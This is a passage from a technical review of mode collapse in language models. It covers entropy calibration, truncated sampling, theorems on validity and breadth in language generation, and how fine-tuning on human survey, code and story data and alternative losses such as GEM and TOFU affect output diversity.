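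The direction of this error matters more than its size for the data-shortage explanation of mode collapse. In all four families, entropy rose as the generated text grew longer, while the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. Base models generating long text at temperature 1 therefore become too random, which is the opposite of collapse. The extra randomness does not add useful variety. Among passages by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the highest-entropy ones were incoherent strings of words and symbols, while the lowest-entropy ones were repetitive or copied from training text.

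Entropy per token can also fail to show a lack of variety at a higher level. If a model always told the same story but varied the wording randomly, its entropy would be too high even though readers would find it repetitive. The drift in long texts therefore doesn't rule out collapse in a base model's choice of plot or in its one-word answers.

### Repairs that reduce diversity

Chatbots produce long, coherent replies, so something must limit their randomness. Cao and colleagues tested two possible causes, lower temperature and instruction tuning, on the same data. Lowering the temperature from 1 to between 0.95 and 0.8 reduced the entropy but raised the loss on human text, which means the model covered that text less well. Instruction tuning had the same two effects in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. In Qwen2.5, tuning changed the larger models more, and the largest ended up with too little entropy.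 The tuned Llama 3 models were an exception, with a larger calibration error than their base versions, but Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the tokenizer settings.

Tuned models have a higher loss partly because developers tune them to answer users, not to continue Wikipedia articles. The comparison also covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show which stage lowers the entropy.

The other standard fix is truncated sampling, which removes unlikely tokens before each draw. Besides top-p, common rules are top-k, which keeps the k most likely tokens, and min-p, which drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. People use these rules because cross-entropy training leaves a little probability on impossible tokens, which is enough to cause the drift over hundreds of steps.

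Truncation would restore the right diversity if every wrong token ranked below every right one. In the survey example, suppose a model puts 20% of its probability on answers that nobody gives. If this 20% is spread over a thousand wrong answers, a cutoff after the third answer removes them all and restores the true shares of 50, 30 and 20%. But if it all goes to a single wrong answer D, then D ranks above C, which has 16%, and any cutoff that removes D also removes C. Keeping only A and B gives them 62.5 and 37.5%, and R rises from 0.75 to 1.40, so truncation has turned an over-dispersed model into a collapsed one.

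*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this ranking problem in real models. The researchers tested whether a token was a valid continuation by adding it to a text, letting the model finish with its most likely tokens, and having another language model judge the result. In a story-writing task with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, valid tokens were mixed with invalid ones far down the ranking, so a strict cutoff excluded many valid tokens and a loose one admitted many invalid ones. The researchers then extended the test to sequences of up to three tokens and let the cutoff vary freely from step to step. Even the best possible cutoffs faced this trade-off, and it worsened with each step.

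The losses multiply with each step, so if each cutoff keeps 90% of the valid continuations, 12% of valid texts remain reachable after 20 steps and 0.5% after 50. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that the reachable share of valid texts shrinks exponentially with the number of steps that have such a trade-off. They also tested nine sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models. Cutoffs strict enough that 80% of the surviving tokens were valid kept only a small part of the valid continuations, and larger models did not reliably keep more.

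Their definition of diversity treats all valid answers as equally desirable, so a model that matched the uneven habits of human writers would fall short of their maximum even with R = 1. This affects their claim that models concentrate too much probability on a few valid tokens. It matters less for the ranking problem, because a cutoff that removes valid alternatives narrows the output no matter how much probability those alternatives should have.

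A model can, in theory, gain coherence without losing coverage. Braverman and colleagues showed that applying a temperature to the probabilities of whole texts instead of single tokens can calibrate entropy without raising the loss. This is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible text. Cao and colleagues prove that a less computationally demanding procedure also works in principle. It lowers a token's probability if the text after it is likely to become chaotic, whereas truncation depends only on the token's current probability. The proof assumes that another model can learn to predict this future entropy accurately. The procedure is not yet usable because it would need a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

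### Valid output and full coverage

In a different branch of theory, *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that for most interesting families of languages, no learner can produce only valid text and still cover all of it. Here a language is any infinite set of strings, which stands for everything that would be correct to say. The learner has a list of candidate languages and sees an ever-growing sample from one of them, the target. Validity means that the learner eventually produces nothing outside the target, and breadth means that it can eventually produce every string in the target that it has not yet seen. Kalavasis and colleagues define mode collapse as a failure of breadth.

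For example, suppose one candidate language contains all whole numbers, and each of the others contains every even number plus the odd numbers up to some limit. If the largest odd number in the sample so far is 101, the target's odd numbers may stop there, or the target may contain all whole numbers. A learner that could output 103 might be wrong, and one that outputs no odd number above 101 might leave out infinitely many valid numbers. No finite sample can settle whether the odd numbers stop. A learner that outputs only even numbers is always right, which fits an earlier theorem by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that valid generation without breadth is possible for every countable list of languages.

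The proof works by contradiction. If a learner could eventually produce exactly the strings of the target, an observer could identify the target among the candidates by testing which strings the learner can produce. But classical results by Gold and Angluin show that for most families no procedure can identify the target from valid examples alone. The argument needs a reliable test of whether the learner can produce a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that such a test exists for any system that writes one token at a time, including language models.

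*Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (April 2026) cites an earlier proof that a learner can always stay valid and still cover at least half of the target, measured as a long-run average along a fixed ordering of the strings. No larger fraction can be guaranteed for every family. In the example, the even numbers are exactly half of all whole numbers. If the sample comes from only part of the target, the guarantee shrinks to half of that part's density, according to *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025).

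An average can hide long gaps, so *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) requires substantial coverage in every sufficiently large stretch of the ordering. Under this stricter measure, the best achievable coverage depends on the target, and a learner that achieves the best coverage on one target may have to accept less than the best on another. Tolerating errors doesn't always improve coverage. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a family for which a learner can cover only a vanishing share of the target, however high its rate of invalid output.

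These theorems use "limit" and "mode collapse" differently from the cross-entropy argument. They concern which strings a learner can produce at all as the number of examples grows without bound, while the cross-entropy argument concerns how probable each answer is as the loss approaches its minimum. A model can therefore be collapsed in one sense but not the other. The narrow survey model is collapsed by the measure R but has full breadth. A model that matches a population perfectly, except that it can never produce one very rare answer, has R close to 1 but is collapsed in the theorems' sense.

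A language model that samples from an ordinary softmax without truncation gives every token some probability, so it could produce any string. It therefore has full breadth but always fails the validity requirement. By this standard, the repetitiveness people complain about in chatbots is not mode collapse.

The two results are compatible because the impossibility theorem requires every invalid string to have a probability of exactly zero, while the cross-entropy argument requires only a small KL. If all the training text is valid, a model with a KL of 0.01 over complete answers produces invalid ones at most 1% of the time, and it can still produce everything in the data. When the language is infinite, the model that copies its sample always omits infinitely many strings, so it never achieves breadth. Its expected collision probability, C + (1 − C)/m, still approaches that of its data as m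 grows, even for families of languages that no learner can identify.

With any finite training sample, matching the data can still reduce validity somewhat. Kalavasis and colleagues compare their theorem with one by Kalai and Vempala about models with calibrated probabilities. Under some assumptions about the data, such a model must produce false statements at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. That share closely parallels the quantity that governs derailing in the rare-token model of Cao and colleagues. To get the rate of false statements any lower, a developer has to give up some calibration, for example by truncation.

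The impossibility result no longer holds if the learner also sees invalid strings marked as invalid. In the example, a label saying that 103 is not in the language would settle the question. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with such negative examples, validity and breadth are compatible for every countable family. They take this as evidence that feedback in post-training could reduce false output while also limiting collapse. Post-training would then be a possible remedy for lost diversity, although the rival explanation is that it causes the loss. But the theorem assumes correct labels and a learner designed to use them. A reward model instead scores some valid answers above others, and the theorem does not guarantee that training on those scores preserves the lower-scoring ones.

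## Does more data from the target population restore its diversity?

Fine-tuning on human answers brings a collapsed model's diversity close to that of the people who gave the answers, at least for survey questions and short programs. For stories, there is less evidence, and fine-tuning closes only part of the gap. These results don't show why the models had collapsed, because the same training would correct a collapse with almost any cause.

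### Survey answers

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters each, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a correction to them. The correction to each weight matrix is a scaled product of two thin matrices, which together contain far fewer numbers than the weight matrix. The trained numbers came to less than 1% of each model's parameter count.

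The answers came from 376 questions in the General Social Survey (GSS), which has covered American adults' attitudes since 1972; 44 in the American National Election Studies (ANES), which cover US politics; and 53 in the World Values Survey (WVS), which compares values across countries. Each prompt described a person by traits such as age, sex, region and education, then contained a question with lettered options and an instruction to answer with a single letter. Training minimized cross-entropy on the letter that a real respondent with those traits had chosen. The smallest training sets had about ten answers, and the largest had 4.7 million for the GSS and more than 1.4 million for the other two surveys.

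To calculate R, the researchers read the model's probabilities for the option letters, which avoids sampling noise. For the human figure, they counted how often two different respondents from the same demographic group gave the same answer, using only groups with at least 60 answers to the question. The table gives the median R before fine-tuning over all combinations of question and group, with the highest median at any training size in brackets.

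| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 (1.95) | 2.42 (1.92) | 2.05 (1.95) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 (2.19) | 2.92 (2.72) | 2.53 (2.43) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 (1.18) | 2.02 (1.76) | 1.77 (1.97) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 (2.22) | 1.04 (1.39) | 1.10 (1.34) |

Three of the models began with between a third and two thirds of the human number of effective answers, and all three did worst on the WVS. With more than roughly 3,000 training examples, R stayed within 10% of 1 for all twelve combinations of model and survey. With the largest training sets, every median R was between 0.99 and 1.02.

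Small training sets sometimes made calibration worse. Qwen3.5-2B started almost calibrated, but fine-tuning on a little data raised its value to 2.22 on the GSS before more data brought it back down. Qwen3.5-4B also rose above its starting value on the ANES. Sampling error in very small training sets can have this effect. A researcher with only a few human responses could therefore reduce a model's diversity by training on them.

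Diversity recovers surprisingly quickly. On the GSS, 3,000 examples amount to eight answers per question and fewer than one for every six of the combinations tested. A model that only copied the frequencies in those examples would still be badly collapsed. The fine-tuned models must have learned something that transfers between questions, perhaps little more than how widely survey answers generally vary.

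### The right spread and the right answers

Because R measures only spread, Skobelev and colleagues also calculated the total variation distance between the model's answers and the human ones, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions match. Before fine-tuning, the median distance was between 0.318 and 0.763 for every model and survey. So even Qwen3.5-2B, whose R close to 1 means its answers were about as diverse as the population's, had about a third or more of its probability on the wrong answers.

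With the largest training sets, the median total variation distance fell to between 0.057 and 0.109, and the median KL divergence fell to between 0.012 and 0.045 nats. At those divergences, the theorem on the collision gap allows a gap of 0.11 to 0.21, but the median gaps were 0.018 to 0.031. The total variation distance shrank almost steadily as the training sets grew into the millions. R was already near 1 after a few thousand examples, so learning how much people disagree took far less data than learning which answers they give.

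These human figures include people whose answers the models had trained on. When the researchers used only respondents they had kept out of training, the final medians of R were 1.01 to 1.05. When they also excluded people whose answers they had used to monitor training, the medians were 1.03 to 1.08. For the remaining respondents, the median total variation distance was 0.187 to 0.282, but much of that is noise because some comparisons used only five answers. Even a model that exactly matched a population split 50/30/20 would differ from five people drawn at random from it by about 0.25 on average.

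### New questions and new surveys

Skobelev and colleagues tested their models on new people but not on new questions. To replace a survey, a model needs to work on questions nobody has answered yet.

*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) describes such a test, in which fine-tuning improved predictions for countries and questions absent from the training data, and for an entirely new survey. The models still did especially poorly on unseen questions, and their predictions were less diverse than the human answers both before and after fine-tuning. This is consistent with the theorem, because a model can have a large KL on an unseen question however well it has learned the others. But it means that adding data from the target population may fail to restore diversity on questions the data doesn't cover, where a remedy would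 be most useful.

More varied training questions might help. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,362 survey questions for this purpose in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. They trained on the share of each group that chose each answer instead of on individual responses, using forward KL as the loss, which has the same minimum as cross-entropy.

*Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models with seven surveys and found that the models reduced varied populations to a few simple types. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on 1,000 records, and Skobelev and colleagues report that its data became more realistic on surveys outside the training set. Xie and colleagues call these results preliminary. Besides the spread of single answers, their benchmark covers many other properties,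 including how answers relate to one another and the order of events in people's lives, so the improvement doesn't show that R changed.

The broadest evidence on transfer comes from Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*. They collected over 90 tasks from more than 40 data sources, including opinion surveys, people's preferences between chatbots, and draws from random number distributions. Each task has many acceptable outputs. They trained base models from three families on these tasks with ordinary cross-entropy, for one pass through the data, and tested them on held-out sources. On multiple-choice tasks, the trained models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. On free-text tasks, they did better in 4 comparisons, worse in 1 and about the same in 28.

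The WVS was one of the held-out sources. For Gemma 3 12B, the loss on individual respondents' answers fell from 1.50 to 1.36, and the entire drop is a reduction in KL. Training on other populations therefore modestly improved the fit to this one. The free-text results suggest that the benefit is even smaller for longer outputs.

### Short programs

Skobelev and colleagues also compared the structure of solutions to programming-contest problems from the CodeNet collection. They converted each Python program into an abstract syntax tree, which represents its operations and how they nest, and ignored comments, formatting and variable names. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of nodes that must be added, deleted or relabeled to turn one into the other. They divided this distance by the total number of nodes in both trees and subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity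 score. For example, two human solutions to one problem had trees of 34 nodes each and were two edits apart, so their similarity was 1 − 2/68 = 0.97.

Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 2,647 problems, both before and after fine-tuning on human solutions that had passed the contest's tests. The similarity score works only for valid Python, so the researchers excluded programs that did not parse. The ratios below are medians over the problems for which a model wrote at least two valid programs both before and after fine-tuning.

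| Model | R before | R after | Valid Python before | Valid Python after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 89.7% |

All four ratios moved toward 1, two from above and two from below, so fine-tuning on human data doesn't simply make every model more varied. The collapse and recovery of Gemma 3 4B is the clearest case, since nearly all its programs were valid throughout. Gemma 2 2B had little room to improve.

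The Qwen results are harder to interpret. Before fine-tuning, most of the models' output was not valid Python, and the programs that were valid may not be representative. The two models also ran with different default settings, which made the larger one write out its reasoning first. The human programs had all passed the contest's tests, but the models' programs only had to parse, so some of the models' initial variety may have come from incorrect solutions. The human sample can also include several revisions of one person's program, which makes people look more alike than they are.

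### Stories

Open-ended writing is the harder test because it has many more acceptable answers, and the gap in diversity between people and models is also large. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, a study from October 2026, had people and models write stories and revise them repeatedly. The study's diversity score was 0.53 for the human stories and 0.19 for the AI ones. The models' revisions mostly changed the wording and kept the plot.

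In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) tried to close the diversity gap between model-written and human fiction. They trained the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 18 million tokens of novels and stories. The resulting model followed instructions poorly, so they added to its weights 60% of the difference between Meta's instruction-tuned and base versions. They then generated ten stories for each of 100 prompts and measured the average embedding distance between stories written for the same prompt. Subtracting each average from 1 gives an average similarity, from which R can be calculated.

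| Source of the stories | Average distance | R |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.297 | 1 |
| Instruction-tuned Llama | 0.125 | 1.24 |
| After training on human fiction | 0.174 | 1.17 |
| After further training with a reward for variety | 0.226 | 1.10 |

Training on human fiction closed a little over a quarter of the gap in distance, and about a sixth for Gemma 2 9B. The values of R look mild because two stories written for the same prompt always score as fairly similar on this measure.

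Even this partial success isn't clearly due to the fiction. The researchers had also left out 40% of the weight changes from Meta's post-training, and diversity fell as they restored more of them, so the figure of 0.174 combines both effects. Quality also fell, with only 11% of the stories complete, compared with 73% for the original model. The reward training, which also scored quality, raised that share to over 98%.

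The failure to reach the human level is also weak evidence against the data-shortage explanation. Chapters from published novels are not samples of what people write in reply to a short prompt, and 18 million tokens is a small amount of data for a target with so many possible answers. A closer equivalent of the survey experiment would be to train on increasing numbers of human stories written for the same kinds of prompts and check whether R kept falling.

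### A cure is not a cause

Suppose a model's survey answers match a population exactly. A developer then trains it toward a reward until R reaches 2, and a researcher fine-tunes it on survey answers until R returns to 1. The researcher's graph would look like those for the Gemma models, even though reward training caused the collapse. The theorem applies to any model that gets close enough to the data, whatever its history, so we can't infer that history from successful fine-tuning.

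In Skobelev and colleagues' experiments with artificial languages, the models began with random weights, so their errors had to come from the limited sample and the training. The survey models had already gone through their developers' post-training, so their initial collapse could have come from pre-training, supervised fine-tuning or anything after it. Skobelev and colleagues conclude that finite-sample error can produce the wrong diversity, not that it did so in the survey models.

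Other remedies work without any data from the target population. One is to change the temperature. Skobelev and colleagues prove that raising it can only lower the collision probability, and that some temperature usually gives R = 1, though it never changes how the model ranks the answers. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C shares of 20, 10 and 70% when the human shares are 50, 30 and 20%. At a temperature of about 2.2 its shares become 29, 21 and 50%, so R is 1 but the model's most common answer is still C instead of A. Another remedy is to reward variety. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos did this with the instruction-tuned Llama, using no additional fiction, the distance between stories rose from 0.125 to 0.167, almost as much as with 18 million tokens of fiction. Inferring a cause from each successful remedy would give incompatible explanations of the same collapse, so a remedy's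 success does not by itself show what caused it.

Some remedies recover variety that the model already had. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, restored a block of layers in instruction-tuned models (six layers in Llama 3.1 8B) to their pre-trained weights, with no further training. Across three models, diversity in jokes, poems and stories rose by 42.5% on average, while a judge model's quality scores fell by 2.1%. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US national park, the entropy of the correct answers more than doubled. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, instead fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on 12,000 texts written jointly by an instruction-tuned model and its base version. Llama 3.1 8B learned from texts by its own two versions, and the average distance between its stories rose from 0.309 to 0.458 on their measure,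 although the stories became less relevant to the prompts.

Neither experiment used new human data, so a shortage of it can't be the whole reason these models had become repetitive. But neither compared the restored variety with people's. The base models might have been too random, in which case some narrowing was an improvement.

Sorensen and colleagues did use human answers in their comparison. They gave models a World Values Survey respondent's earlier answers and had them predict the next one. The base version of Gemma 3 12B had a loss of 1.50, while the instruction-tuned version had a loss of 4.10 even with the best of three prompt formats. Yet their top guesses were right about equally often, 42.1% and 40.4% of the time. The instruction-tuned model could apparently still pick out the likely answer but gave far too little probability to the others. The base model had the same pre-training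 data and no extra survey answers, so something in post-training caused most of the increase in loss. For Llama 3.1 8B, the loss rose only from 1.57 to 1.76, which suggests that the harm depends heavily on the developer's methods.

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), every base model tested also wrote more varied continuations of Reddit dialogues than its instruction-tuned version, in both wording and meaning.

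Qwen3.5-2B had gone through post-training and still started with R near 1, so post-training does not always collapse survey answers. However, it is a single small model, and its answers were far from the human distribution, so its errors may have produced the right amount of spread by chance. The model also weakens the data-shortage explanation, because it had the right diversity without any fine-tuning on the surveys. A shortage of data would explain why a model is wrong about a population, but not why three of the four models were too narrow.

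### What an advocate of data shortage can reply

The best reply is that the shortage is in the post-training data. A base model may have been trained on a great deal of public opinion, but post-training trains it to respond as an assistant, using examples that contain few cases of many people answering the same question differently. Nothing in that stage keeps the model's survey answers varied while its weights change. The theorem implies that the collapse would have been small if the developers had mixed in enough real survey responses, so in that sense the missing data are a cause.

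This reply is reasonable, but it gives up much of the disagreement with the other explanations. It implies that the collapse requires both a training stage that narrows the model and too little data to counteract the narrowing, so leaving out that stage would have prevented the collapse too. The explanation also risks becoming impossible to refute, since an advocate could attribute any remaining collapse to a lack of relevant data. To avoid this, the advocate has to say in advance which data count as relevant and roughly how many examples should be enough.

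An experiment could test the claim by reversing the usual order of training. Researchers would first fine-tune a model on survey answers until R was close to 1 for held-out respondents, then run ordinary preference tuning or reinforcement learning on unrelated prompts. If R rose back to 2, a lack of survey answers would be a poor explanation for the rise, because the model had already seen enough of them. If R stayed near 1, the advocate would have good evidence that enough data protects a model's diversity through later training.

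An easier test would repeat the survey experiment with 3,000 varied answers from an unrelated domain, since the models may have recovered quickly on the GSS only by learning to spread their answers out. If unrelated answers restored R equally well, the recovery would not have required data from the target population. If R instead leveled off well above 1 on the training questions, even as the number of human answers grew into the millions, training would not be getting close enough to the minimum for the theorem to matter in practice. R did not level off this way in the survey models, but each survey question had only a small fixed set of possible answers, whereas a story prompt has a vast number.

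## Why does supervised fine-tuning often narrow outputs?

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes cross-entropy, so in theory it should make a model's outputs as varied as its training replies. Yet researchers often find that outputs become more alike after it. One reason is that the model memorizes the single reply it saw for each prompt and misses the other replies people might have given. Another is that the training replies are much less varied than human writing, so a model that fits them well also produces less varied outputs.

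### Memorizing the only reply

Fine-tuning datasets usually pair each prompt with one reply, so the training loss on such a prompt is lowest when the model gives that reply a probability of 1. This is an extreme case of finite-sample error, with one observation per prompt. Training often makes several passes (epochs) through the dataset, which can bring the model closer to that minimum.

Such memorization doesn't contradict the theorem, because Skobelev and colleagues' bound uses the loss on the whole target population, which can rise even as the training loss approaches zero.

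*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how cross-entropy favors the observed reply one token at a time. Each training step raises the observed token's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. If four tokens have probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10% and the third is the observed one, their scores change in the proportions −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. Training on "I like coffee" therefore makes the model less likely to write "tea", which is just as sensible. Other examples in a large and varied dataset would make "tea" more likely again, but little offsets the drop when a single reply is repeated over several epochs.

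Memorizing the training data can also affect a model's outputs on new prompts. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple linear classifier to show why. Once the classifier separates all its training examples correctly, making its weights larger always reduces the training loss further, but also pushes its probabilities toward 0 or 1 on new examples. Dang and colleagues think something similar happens in large models, though their proof covers only the linear case.

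Measurements on language models fit this account. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 300 difficult science questions and tested it on others from the same set. Perplexity on the reference solutions, the exponential of the average loss per token, fell from 4.8 to 4.5 in the first two epochs, then rose to 40.5 by the tenth, while accuracy stayed between 21 and 25%. The whole increase in loss, 2.2 nats per token, is an increase in KL divergence.

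Ruan and colleagues compared a model's performance on math problems after three and ten epochs. Its accuracy on a single attempt was about the same, at 75.6% and 76.4%. But given three or more attempts, it was less likely to solve a problem at least once after ten epochs than after three. They recommend stopping after one to four epochs.

### One attempt and many attempts

A model that solves a problem with probability ρ on one attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ. Fine-tuning can therefore raise average success on one attempt but lower it over several. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of two problems. Its average success is 50% on one attempt and 94% within four. If fine-tuning changes these chances to 100% and 20%, average success rises to 60% on one attempt but falls to 80% within four.

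Dang and colleagues saw this pattern when they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased math problems. Success on one attempt kept improving, while success within 4 or 32 attempts peaked much earlier and then declined. As training went on, the 100 solutions they sampled from Gemma for each test problem had fewer distinct final answers and sequences of arithmetic steps and varied less in meaning, until most of the probability was on a single line of reasoning.

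Some loss of variety is desirable in mathematics, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different answers. But eliminating mistakes can't lower the chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts, so the decline in that chance means the model had become more confident in a wrong answer on some problems.

Averaging the weights of a late checkpoint with those from the end of the first epoch restored almost all the success over many attempts, and also improved success on a single attempt. Raising the temperature did not do both. But the decline doesn't always happen. When Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on 114,000 problems with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, success over many attempts kept rising, but more slowly than before. That run used a larger model, more data and fewer epochs, so we can't tell which of these prevented the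 decline.

### Changing the loss

Li and colleagues designed a replacement for cross-entropy called GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization). Its simplest version lowers only the score of the model's top choice when that choice is wrong, and stops once the observed token is the most likely one. The version they tested is more gradual and lowers each competing token's score in proportion to the token's probability at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, so it lowers unlikely tokens less than cross-entropy does. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and the observed one is at 90%, cross-entropy lowers the other with a strength of 0.10 and GEM with 0.042. At 99%, the strengths are 0.010 and 0.0014.

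*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) proves that GEM is equivalent to training the model's temperature-0.7 distribution with cross-entropy. People then sample at temperature 1, where the distribution is flatter, so GEM doesn't calibrate a model to its training data even when data are unlimited. On the survey question, it would give shares of 45, 31 and 24%, with an R of 0.94. When each prompt has a single reply, the optimum still gives that reply a probability of 1, but the model approaches it more slowly. GEM's benefit therefore depends on stopping training before the optimum.

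In Li and colleagues' main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B trained for three epochs had an output entropy of 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM. On a programming benchmark, the two models did about equally well with one attempt (32.7% and 32.6%), but success within 100 attempts was 75.5% with cross-entropy and 82.5% with GEM. GEM also reduced the average drop on six general benchmarks from 1.5 points to 0.3, so it seems to preserve knowledge as well as variety.

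Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that cross-entropy also neglects rare patterns within the fine-tuning data. Their loss, TOFU (tempered focal), takes GEM's cross-entropy at a reduced temperature and multiplies it by a weight that is small for tokens the model already predicts well. The weight is

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

where p is the probability of the observed token and γ sets how strongly the loss favors poorly predicted tokens. With γ = 2, a token at 90% has a weight of 0.03 and one at 20% has a weight of 1.16. The next table compares versions of a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset. Overlap measures shared words and phrases among replies to the same prompt on a scale from 0 to 100, and a language model judged quality from 0 to 5.

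| Training | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, short instructions | Quality, short instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |

TOFU thus recovers most of the base model's variety in wording with a small loss of quality. In math, it raised the chance of finding at least one correct solution in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but average success per attempt fell in eight of them, once by 13 points. GEM did worse than cross-entropy over many attempts on one of the three math benchmarks, for every model tested. None of these experiments included a human target, so they show that variety increased but not that R moved closer to 1.

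In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) designed another loss that encourages diversity more at some tokens than at others. After reinforcement learning, two models first trained with this loss scored 2.06 and 1.20 points higher than models first trained with cross-entropy.

Developers could also keep cross-entropy and supply more replies per prompt. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes doing this with machine-written variants of each answer, filtered to keep the meaning the same. Such variants can diversify a model's wording, but they can't teach it the range of opinions or plots that people would produce.

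### Matching narrow data

Memorization can't easily explain a loss of diversity after one pass through the data, since the model has seen each reply only once. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found a substantial loss under these conditions. They trained base models of three sizes and fine-tuned each for one epoch on Tülu 3, a public instruction dataset, without reinforcement learning. The models then wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model labeled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes, and the researchers measured diversity as the average entropy of these labels. The last row of the table shows their own method for keeping stories varied.

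| Model | 0.6B parameters | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

Across training settings, the models that better predicted held-out replies from the fine-tuning data wrote less varied stories. Training on more examples also reduced variety. If memorization were the cause, the less varied models would have predicted held-out replies worse, and more examples would have increased variety by reducing memorization. The results make sense if the replies themselves cover few kinds of story, since a model that fits them better will also cover few kinds.

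Springer and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling how varied the data were. They built training sets of about 200,000 short stories, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, the entropy of topics in the model's stories rose and fell with that of the training set. A model that matched the five-topic data perfectly would have a topic collision probability of 1/5, compared with 1/48 for the 48-topic set, so its R would be 1 relative to its own data and 9.6 relative to the 48-topic set.

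Narrowing may also get worse as models grow. Springer and colleagues compared released base models with their chat versions in two families, Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger chat models wrote less varied ones, a trend that Zhang and colleagues had already noticed in NoveltyBench. Asking a chat model for several different stories at once helped but did not close the gap. Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models lose more variety because they fit the fine-tuning data more closely. However, the chat models had also had preference tuning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. In the three models that Springer and colleagues trained themselves, entropy fell by 1.38 in the smallest, 1.83 in the next and 1.68 in the largest, which is only weak evidence of a trend.

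How much diversity a model loses also depends on where its training replies come from. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that an Olmo 3 model trained on replies from two teacher models lost more diversity in supervised fine-tuning than one trained on replies from many sources.

### Keeping the topics and changing the replies

Annotation-anchored training, the method in the last row of the table, separates what a reply is about from how it is written. If z stands for the content (topic, setting, characters), the probability of a reply y to a prompt x is

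P(y|x) = Σ R(z|x) Q(y|x, z)

where the sum runs over the possible contents. Here R(z|x) is the distribution of contents, not the collision ratio, and Q is the distribution of texts with that content. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both. Springer and colleagues wanted to keep the contents from pre-training and learn only the writing from the fine-tuning data.

During pre-training, the model trained on text with short tags, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad", before each chunk, so it learned to generate tags as well as text. During fine-tuning, each reply also had tags before it, but the loss excluded them, so the model learned to write replies for given tags and received no direct training on which tags to choose. When it answers a prompt, the model first generates tags and then a reply that fits them.

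For the largest model, entropy dropped by 0.26 instead of 1.68, about six times less. The drop was 3.7 times smaller for the smallest model and 2.3 times smaller for the middle one. Accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly changed. Removing either the tagged pre-training or the tags before each answer eliminated most of the benefit. Because the method depends on tagged pre-training, a developer can't simply apply it to an existing base model.

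This experiment also supports the theorem's explanation of narrowing. Both methods used cross-entropy on the same fine-tuning replies, but only ordinary fine-tuning trained the model to match their narrow range of content. However, the experiment compared the results with base models, so it doesn't show that the restored variety matches people's.

### Elias and the lighthouse

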